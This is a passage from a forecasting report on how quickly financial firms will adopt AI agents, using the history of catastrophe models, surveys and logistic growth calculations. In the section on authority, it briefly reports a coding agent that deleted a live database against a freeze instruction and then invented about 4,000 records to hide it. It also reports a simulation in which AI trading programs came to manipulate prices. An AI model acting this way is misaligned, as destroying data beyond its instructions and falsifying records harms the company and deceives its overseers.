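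McGavick says insurers first exclude a new technology from coverage, then use it to cut their own costs, and eventually look for ways to insure it. If he is right, the same insurer could refuse to cover a bank's AI agents while using agents to process the bank's claims.

Rating agencies have less reason to demand that insurers use AI agents than they had to demand catastrophe models. They needed some estimate of the loss to judge whether an insurer would survive a severe hurricane, but they can see its operating costs in its accounts, whether people or agents do the work. Accordingly, AM Best's advice to regulators on AI claims agents was about controls.

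Auditors are also likely to ask for records and tests. By some estimates, more than 500 firms in Britain alone offer to check AI systems, but Trout and colleagues say that few if any are accredited by the national accreditation service. These firms also have less money at stake than an insurer if they approve a dangerous agent.

Large customers could speed up or slow down the adoption of AI agents. A company that buys insurance for 10,000 delivery vans might require a decision on each claim within an hour, which would be hard to provide without automation. It could also insist that a person review every refusal. Freddie Mac changed mortgage lending within months by recommending credit scores, but it was one of two dominant buyers of mortgages, and few customers have as much power over a bank or insurer.

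### A simulation of insurance and AI adoption

Surveys suggest that better insurance would encourage companies to use AI. Trout and colleagues cite one in which about 60% of business leaders said they had slowed their introduction of AI because they feared errors, and another in which over 90% wanted insurance designed for AI. But people who say they want insurance may not buy it, and those who do may not use more AI.

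In *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (August 2026) tried to estimate the effect by simulating 300 companies, 32 of them financial, over 300 days. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, made decisions for each company every three days. When a company was considering AI, the simulation presented the model with up to three suppliers, and the model scored how ready the company was to adopt. If the score passed a threshold, the company could negotiate a contract.

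The losses came from a real AI agent, which performed 68,058 office tasks such as tidying folders and drafting emails. The program converted the agent's mistakes into costs for the imaginary companies. Companies could insure against these costs in one version of the simulation but not in the other. Yuan and colleagues ran the two versions side by side three times, using the same random starting conditions for both versions each time.

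With insurance, 84.4% of companies were using AI at the end of the runs, compared with 75.0% without it. Bankruptcies averaged 1.3 with insurance and 4.3 without it. The gap in adoption averaged 26 to 30 percentage points over each run and was larger earlier on than at the end, so insurance mainly made companies adopt sooner.

The final gaps in the three pairs of runs were 5.9, 13.4 and 8.9 percentage points. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the average gap is wide, from roughly 0 to 19 points. The interval covers only the randomness within the simulation, not the possibility that real companies behave differently from the simulated ones.

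Part of the result also follows directly from the program's rules. When insurance is unavailable, the program reduces the weight of other companies' adoption by 20%, so if half of a company's neighbours use AI, the company treats the figure as 40%. If insurance is available and all the neighbours that use AI have it, the company treats the figure as at least 45%. Available insurance also directly lowers the threshold for adoption by up to 0.01. These effects are small, but under other rules, uninsured losses increase a company's "panic", which raises the threshold.

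The simulation therefore shows how far adoption could rise if insurance reassures companies, but it is poor evidence that insurance does reassure them. It also does not model insured companies becoming more careless, the riskiest companies buying the most insurance, or companies having to explain a refused loan to a regulator. By the end of the simulation, 97% of AI users had cover, whereas Rosanes describes a patchy market.

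### How else do agents differ from catastrophe models?

| Condition | Catastrophe models | AI agents | Effect on adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Decades to test storm frequencies | Often hundreds of results a week | Speeding |
| Authority | Give an estimate | Can act on it | Slowing for decision use |
| Range of tasks | One kind of disaster | Many kinds of work | Ambiguous |
| Cost | Substantial yearly fees | Rapidly falling cost for the same ability | Speeding |
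| Outside pressure | Reinsurers and rating agencies wanted the output | Insurers want controls or exclude losses | Slowing now, ambiguous later |

Frequent feedback makes a shock less necessary for adoption. An insurer can compare a claims agent with its adjusters every month and gradually give the agent more work. Adoption could then be fast without a sudden jump. Feedback is slower in lending because borrowers may take years to default, and a customer who is wrongly refused a loan and doesn't contest it may provide no feedback at all.

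An agent's mistakes are more dangerous when it has the authority to act. Trout and colleagues describe a coding agent that deleted a company's live database after being told to freeze all changes, then invented about 4,000 records to hide it. Firms can avoid much of this risk by limiting agents to suggestions, so an accident like this is more likely to keep agents in working use than to remove them from the firm.

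The wide range of tasks that agents can do can both speed and slow their uptake. A bank that has bought agents for its programmers can try them on loan files without finding a new supplier. But an accident in one kind of work can also damage confidence in agents for all the others, as the Hugging Face break-in did at banks. Catastrophe models had a narrower use, so a bad hurricane model gave nobody a reason to distrust credit scores.

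This may change if firms use more specialised agents. McGavick expects small models trained on insurance language to do much of the industry's routine work, though his company's product depends on that idea. An insurer could more easily argue that such an agent has little in common with one that broke into another company.

Falling model costs help adoption, but they reduce the total cost of using an agent by a smaller percentage. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Suppose an insurer spends $100 to process a claim with an agent, with $5 going to the foundation model and $95 to staff, software and supervision. A 13-fold fall in the model's cost would reduce the $5 to about 38 cents, but the total by less than 5%.

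Cheaper models could also reduce the other $95 if the insurer used them for checking. Next year, it could run the model about 13 times on each claim for the price of one run this year, and send the claim to an adjuster only when the runs disagreed. This would catch many random errors but not a mistake that the model makes every time.

### Do organisations set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that how fast its effects arrive will depend more on human and organisational change. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. For example, an agent may soon be excellent at finding the deductible in a policy but still unreliable at judging whether a customer's story is plausible.

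The history of catastrophe models supports much of this argument. AIR's model was no better after Andrew than before, and insurers still had to reorganise before they could make full use of it. But the same history shows that a shock can make organisations change much faster than usual, so their slowness in normal times is a poor guide to how fast they would change after one.

McGavick gives a different reason to doubt that organisational change will be slow. At his talk, a sceptical actuary pointed out that people had also promised that data analytics and blockchain would fix the messy documents brokers send to insurers. McGavick answered that brokers had no reason to do the extra work those tools required, while AI can read whatever they send, even a drawing on a napkin. If he is right, insurers could automate this work without asking anyone else to change. His argument is convincing for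 reading documents but less so for paying claims, where the insurer must also decide who supervises the agent and who answers for its mistakes.

New companies can avoid some of this reorganisation, as the Bermuda reinsurers did after Andrew. A new insurer could design its claims department around agents from the start. The Cambridge survey showed little sign of this, with fintechs barely ahead of traditional institutions in using agents beyond pilots. But a shortage of cover also attracted investors to the Bermuda companies.

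## What forecast of AI agents does the evidence support?

By the end of 2030, most financial firms will probably use AI agents regularly. Fewer than half will probably let an agent make decisions about money or customers, and few regulators, if any, will accept an agent's output as evidence. These forecasts are very uncertain because the growth rates taken from the history of catastrophe models differ by a factor of four, and nobody knows how many firms let agents make such decisions today.

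### What the industry expects

In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 81% of the 602 respondents to a question about agentic AI thought it had already been "meaningfully achieved" (24%) or would be by 2030 (57%). The Centre's summary attributes the 81% to industry respondents, but the detailed results also include regulators and AI vendors in that figure. The share was 90% among financial firms and 65% among regulators.

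None of these figures predicts how many firms will adopt agents. Suppose every respondent expected a third of banks to be using agents by 2030 and considered a third "meaningful". The survey would then report 100%, even though every respondent expected two thirds of banks not to be using them.

In the same survey, 44% of respondents expected that by 2030 there would be artificial general intelligence, which the Centre defines as AI that matches people on all tasks. Growth rates from the 1990s will be of little use if that happens, and if it doesn't, the respondents may be too optimistic about agents as well.

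Surveys of executives have a similar problem. Claims Journal's *PwC: Insurance Execs Say Agentic AI Leading Industry Transformation* reports that 54% of 136 insurance executives expected generative and agentic AI to transform their industry more than any other technology over three years. This figure compares the expected effects of different technologies and doesn't estimate how many insurers will use each one.

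Firms' plans for their own business are more useful, because they have a date and can be checked. If firms in the British survey that DIGIT reported carried out their plans, the use of agents for automated messages to customers would roughly double. But at most 9% of firms used agents, or planned to within a year, for any one of three sensitive tasks: carrying out trades, sending payments and approving outcomes for customers.

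Two surveys give very different figures for autonomous agents, probably because they define autonomy differently. According to CIO Dive, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, found in June that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms, or 58% of all the firms, gave them autonomy. Only 2% of British firms reported agents with broad autonomy, but 46% had agents that could act within fixed rules, which is much closer to 58%. A forecast that half of all firms will have "autonomous agents" by 2030 could therefore already be true or be very ambitious, depending on the definition.

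### How earlier forecasts turned out

British firms have predicted fairly well whether they would use AI at all. The plans they reported in 2022 implied that 72% would use it, and the Bank of England found 75% two years later. Firms also reached the level implied by their 2024 plans a year early.

These small differences may not mean much, because different firms answered each time. The Bank of England's *Machine learning in UK financial services* found that two thirds of firms already used machine learning in 2019. Few of them are likely to have abandoned it by 2022, when the figure was 58%.

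Forecasts of how widely firms would use AI within their business look worse. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (2020) surveyed 151 fintechs and traditional institutions in 2019. It found that 16% used AI in all five of the areas it listed, such as risk management and customer service, and 64% expected to within two years. On a logistic curve, that increase requires a growth rate of 1.12 a year, higher than any of the estimates for catastrophe models.

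The Centre did not repeat the question in its 2026 survey, so the forecast cannot be scored exactly. But more than six years after the first survey, only 40% of firms described their overall use of AI as beyond piloting, so 64% were probably not using it throughout the business by 2021.

Two other forecasts are harder to judge. In 2019 British banks expected their typical number of machine-learning applications to almost triple within three years, to 15.5, according to Markets Media's *finance to increase machine learning use*. The Bank of England's 2024 survey gives a median of nine AI uses for all firms and 39 for large UK banks, but no comparable figure for banks of all sizes. Firms in 2024 expected the overall median to rise from nine to 21 by 2027, and the next survey could show whether they were right.

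Executives also expect much larger effects from AI than they have seen so far. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in all industries in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. The technology has improved a great deal, so this could happen, but their experience so far gives little support for it.

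Overall, firms have been better at predicting whether they would have some AI than how much they would do with it. Their plans are therefore a reasonable guide to working use, but a more doubtful guide to decision use, which requires a firm to trust an agent, not just buy one.

### What the three historical growth rates imply

For catastrophe models, the odds of a firm using the tool grew at a rate of 0.21, 0.33 or 0.87 a year, depending on the assumptions. The Cambridge survey found that 23% of firms had moved beyond piloting agents around the start of 2026, which leaves five years to the end of 2030. With the middle rate, the calculation is:

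1. The odds at the start are 0.23/0.77, or 0.299.
2. Over five years the odds grow by a factor of exp(0.33 × 5), or 5.21.
3. The odds at the end of 2030 are 0.299 × 5.21, or 1.56.
4. The share of firms is 1.56/(1 + 1.56), or 61%.

The same steps give the other results in this table.

| Growth rate per year | Beyond piloting, starting from 23% | Decision use, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 46% | 13% |
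| 0.33 | 61% | 22% |
| 0.87 | 96% | 80% |

The 23% comes from a survey, and using it for the whole industry assumes that the firms that replied were typical. The 5% for decision use is an assumption that lies between the 2% of British firms whose agents have broad autonomy and the limit of 9% for each sensitive task. The growth rates are borrowed from another technology, and the calculation also assumes that they stay constant and that every firm could eventually adopt agents.

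The results also depend on the start date. The British survey came out in October 2026, so the 5% may describe the end of that year better than the beginning. In that case only four years remain, and the three results for decision use fall to 11%, 16% and 63%.

Data on AI in British finance provide a rough check on the borrowed rates. The share of firms using AI of any kind rose from 58% in 2022 to 86% in 2026, so the odds rose from 1.38 to 6.14, a growth rate of 0.37 a year. This is close to the middle rate. But if we start from the two thirds of firms that used machine learning in 2019, the rate is only 0.16. The choice of starting survey changes the estimated rate by more than a factor of two, even for AI in one country's financial industry.

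### Cheaper agents, validation problems and shocks

AI agents differ from catastrophe models in ways that could change the growth rate, the starting share or the ceiling (the share of firms that would ever adopt). The table starts from the middle result for decision use, 22%, and makes one change at a time. The size of each change is an assumption.

| Change | What it affects | Decision use at the end of 2030 |
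|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Agents become cheaper and better | The rate rises from 0.33 to 0.5 | 39% |
| Many firms cannot validate agents well enough | The ceiling falls from 100% to 60% | 19% |
| A serious agent accident at the end of 2027 | Half of users stop, and nobody starts for a year | 9% |
| A loss at the end of 2027 that agents would have prevented | The share jumps by 20 percentage points | 53% |

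The growth rate rises only to 0.5 because cheaper foundation models do little to reduce the cost of staff and supervision. The rate could fall if funding for AI became scarce. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) concludes that AI is a real technological revolution in which some types of company show signs of a bubble, including highly valued private developers of foundation models. If investors stopped covering such a developer's losses, it might have to raise its prices or close. A bank could switch suppliers, but it would have to retest its agents.

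A ceiling on adoption makes little difference if growth is slow, because adoption doesn't get near it by 2030. But at the fastest growth rate, a 60% ceiling lowers the 2030 forecast from 80% to 53%. Some kinds of decision may have a lower ceiling than others. 凤凰网 describes a Wharton School simulation in which AI trading programs gradually came to manipulate prices by responding to each other's trades, without communicating. A trading firm could test its own program thoroughly and still miss this problem, because it arises from how several firms' programs interact.

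Other evidence suggests that uptake will not level off at a very low level. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making. Firms let software make decisions when they think they can control it, so their caution may fade as they find better ways to test agents.

In the table, shocks in favour of agents have a larger effect than shocks against them, because few firms use agents for decisions and a share of 9% cannot fall far. But accidents seem more likely than favourable shocks. Most of the incidents of 2026 were failures by agents, and 80% of respondents to the British survey expect the risk of attackers exploiting AI on a large scale to be high or severe within one to three years. A bank that suffers such an attack might buy agents to defend itself while no longer letting its lending agent approve loans.

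With both the faster growth rate of 0.5 and the 60% ceiling, decision use reaches about 32% by the end of 2030.

### How likely is each outcome by the end of 2030?

The probabilities in this section are our own judgement, since no formula gives the likelihood of each change. Those for working use refer to the share of firms that would report, in a repeat of the Cambridge survey, that they had moved beyond piloting agents. Those for decision use refer to the share of firms in the full British survey with an agent that carries out trades, sends payments or approves outcomes for customers.

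| Working use | Probability | Decision use | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | 10% | Below 15% | 15% |
| 45% to 65% | 25% | 15% to 40% | 40% |
| 65% to 85% | 40% | 40% to 70% | 30% |
| Above 85% | 25% | Above 70% | 15% |

The midpoint of the working-use forecast is a little over 70%, higher than the 61% from the middle growth rate, mainly because of the British survey. Most of the gap between that survey's 80% and the Cambridge survey's 23% probably comes from the different firms and definitions, but some is likely to be real growth. Coding agents and office tools are also easy to adopt, and either could move a firm out of the pilot stage.

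Firms can stay in pilots for a long time, which is why the forecast is not higher. Only 40% of the firms in the Cambridge survey had moved beyond piloting AI of any kind, including the machine-learning methods that banks have used for many years.

The midpoint for decision use is about 37%. It is somewhat above the 32% from the combined calculation because agents are improving quickly and a favourable shock would have a large effect. A result below 15% would not be very surprising, though, and could happen if growth is slow, if an accident leads to strict new laws, or if firms find that having a human quickly approve an agent's recommendation saves nearly as much money as full automation.

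Most of the uncertainty about decision use comes from the growth rate. At the middle rate, raising the starting share from 2% to 9% raises the 2030 forecast from 10% to 34%. With a starting share of 5%, moving from the slowest rate to the fastest raises it from 13% to 80%. Asking the same firms the same question in two different years would therefore improve the forecast more than a perfect count of today's users.

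### When might regulators accept an agent's output?

Recognised use needs its own forecast because it depends on regulators' decisions, which need not follow the number of firms using agents. Use counts as recognised here only if a regulator publicly accepts a particular agent's output as evidence. Allowing a firm to use the agent is not enough.

The five older model classes took about 12 years on average to gain recognition. If AI agents first became usable in 2025, which is debatable, they will have been available for six years by the end of 2030. If waiting times are exponentially distributed with a 12-year average, the chance of recognition within six years is 1 − exp(−6/12), or 39%. The chance falls to 31% and 17% with the longer averages of 16 and 32 years, which allow for one and five tools that never gained recognition.

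These calculations treat all regulators alike, so the following probabilities adjust them for what each has done so far.

| Jurisdiction | Chance of recognised use by the end of 2030 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| At least one US state insurance regulator | 35% | Many separate regulators, some already examining insurers' AI |
| Britain | 30% | Regulators are testing AI with firms |
| Singapore | 25% | Its proposed guidelines explicitly include agents |
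| European Union | 15% | Duties for high-risk systems start only in December 2027 |
| US federal banking agencies | 10% | Their guidance on models excludes agents |

An American state will probably be the first to recognise an agent, because there are so many states and only one has to act early. Florida, for example, accepted hurricane models long before California accepted wildfire models for overall rates. The chance that most states will recognise an agent by 2030 is much lower, perhaps 3%.

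Britain has done more than most countries to bring firms and supervisors together. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gives examples of good and poor practice, partly from a programme called AI Live Testing. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) reports that AI is now a core priority for supervisors, who will discuss it regularly with firms. The government also wants wider use of AI, and its *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* mentions payments by agents as an emerging use. These efforts could lead a supervisor to accept an agent's records as evidence, but so far Britain has preferred general duties to approving particular tools.

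The Cambridge survey suggests why regulators may be in no hurry to recognise AI agents. Regulators most often said that the financial firm using AI should answer for its mistakes. A regulator that holds the bank responsible has less need to decide whether the bank's agent is reliable. But 79% of regulators and 69% of firms considered clearer guidance a top priority, and guidance on what counts as good evidence could be a step towards recognition.

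The chance of recognition in at least one of the five places is about 50%. It would be 74% if their decisions were independent, but regulators watch each other closely, and a bad accident in one country could make all of them more cautious.

### Is AI too fast for these comparisons?

The rapid spread of generative AI is good evidence that the historical rates are too slow. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and about three years later 71% of the financial firms in the Cambridge survey were at least piloting generative AI. If 5% were doing so when ChatGPT appeared, the logistic growth rate was about 1.3 a year. At that rate, the use of agents in decisions would rise from 5% to 97% by the end of 2030.

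But the 71% includes pilots, which are much easier to start than to finish. The Cambridge Centre suggests that generative AI spread quickly because firms could buy a finished product and needed few engineers of their own. A finished product also makes an agent easier to try, but the firm must still decide how much authority to give it. Use can also be widespread but light. Yotzov and colleagues found that more than two thirds of executives regularly used AI, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

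Faster progress in AI does not necessarily bring faster approval, because frequent model updates make agents harder to validate. In 2026, while AI was improving rapidly, the European Union postponed its requirements for high-risk credit and insurance systems. Rapid progress is therefore a good reason to raise the forecast for working use and, to a lesser extent, decision use, but it has much less bearing on recognised use.

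Another valid objection is that one analogy proves little. The history of catastrophe models cannot show that agents will spread at a rate of 0.33 a year rather than 0.6. It is also the history of a technology that succeeded, and agents in their present form might not.

For these reasons, the forecast uses the history of catastrophe models mainly to set a range. Without that history, a forecaster would have to rely on opinions about 2030, plans that look one year ahead and British data whose growth rate depends on which survey is used as the starting point. None of these would justify a narrower range. Someone who rejects the analogy entirely should probably give more weight to the extremes in the table, including decision use above 70%.

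### Questions that could prove the forecast wrong

The British survey takes place every two years, according to JD Supra's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services*, so new results should appear in 2028 and 2030. The Cambridge Centre published its two surveys six years apart and may not publish another by 2030. The probabilities are again our own.

| Question | Date | Where to find the answer | Probability of yes |
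|---|---|---|---|
| Will the EU's duties for high-risk credit systems start on 2 December 2027, without another delay? | 2 December 2027 | Official Journal of the European Union | 75% |
| Will at least 15% of firms in the British survey already use agents for any one of the three sensitive tasks? | End of 2028 | Bank of England and FCA survey | 40% |
| Will JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel or Bridgewater publicly say that it lets AI decide trades on its own? | End of 2028 | Company statements or the Financial Times | 35% |
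| If the Cambridge survey is repeated, will at least 65% of firms be beyond piloting agents? | End of 2030 | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | 65% |
| Will a US state insurance regulator have accepted an agent's output as evidence? | End of 2030 | State regulators' orders and rate filings | 35% |

The second question is the most informative about decision use. If the share was 5% in late 2026, it would reach about 7% two years later at the slowest growth rate, 9% at the middle rate and 23% at the fastest. With about 100 firms answering, the margin of error at 9% is 5 to 6 percentage points. The 2028 survey could therefore show whether agents are spreading at the fastest rate, but it could not distinguish the slowest rate from the middle one.
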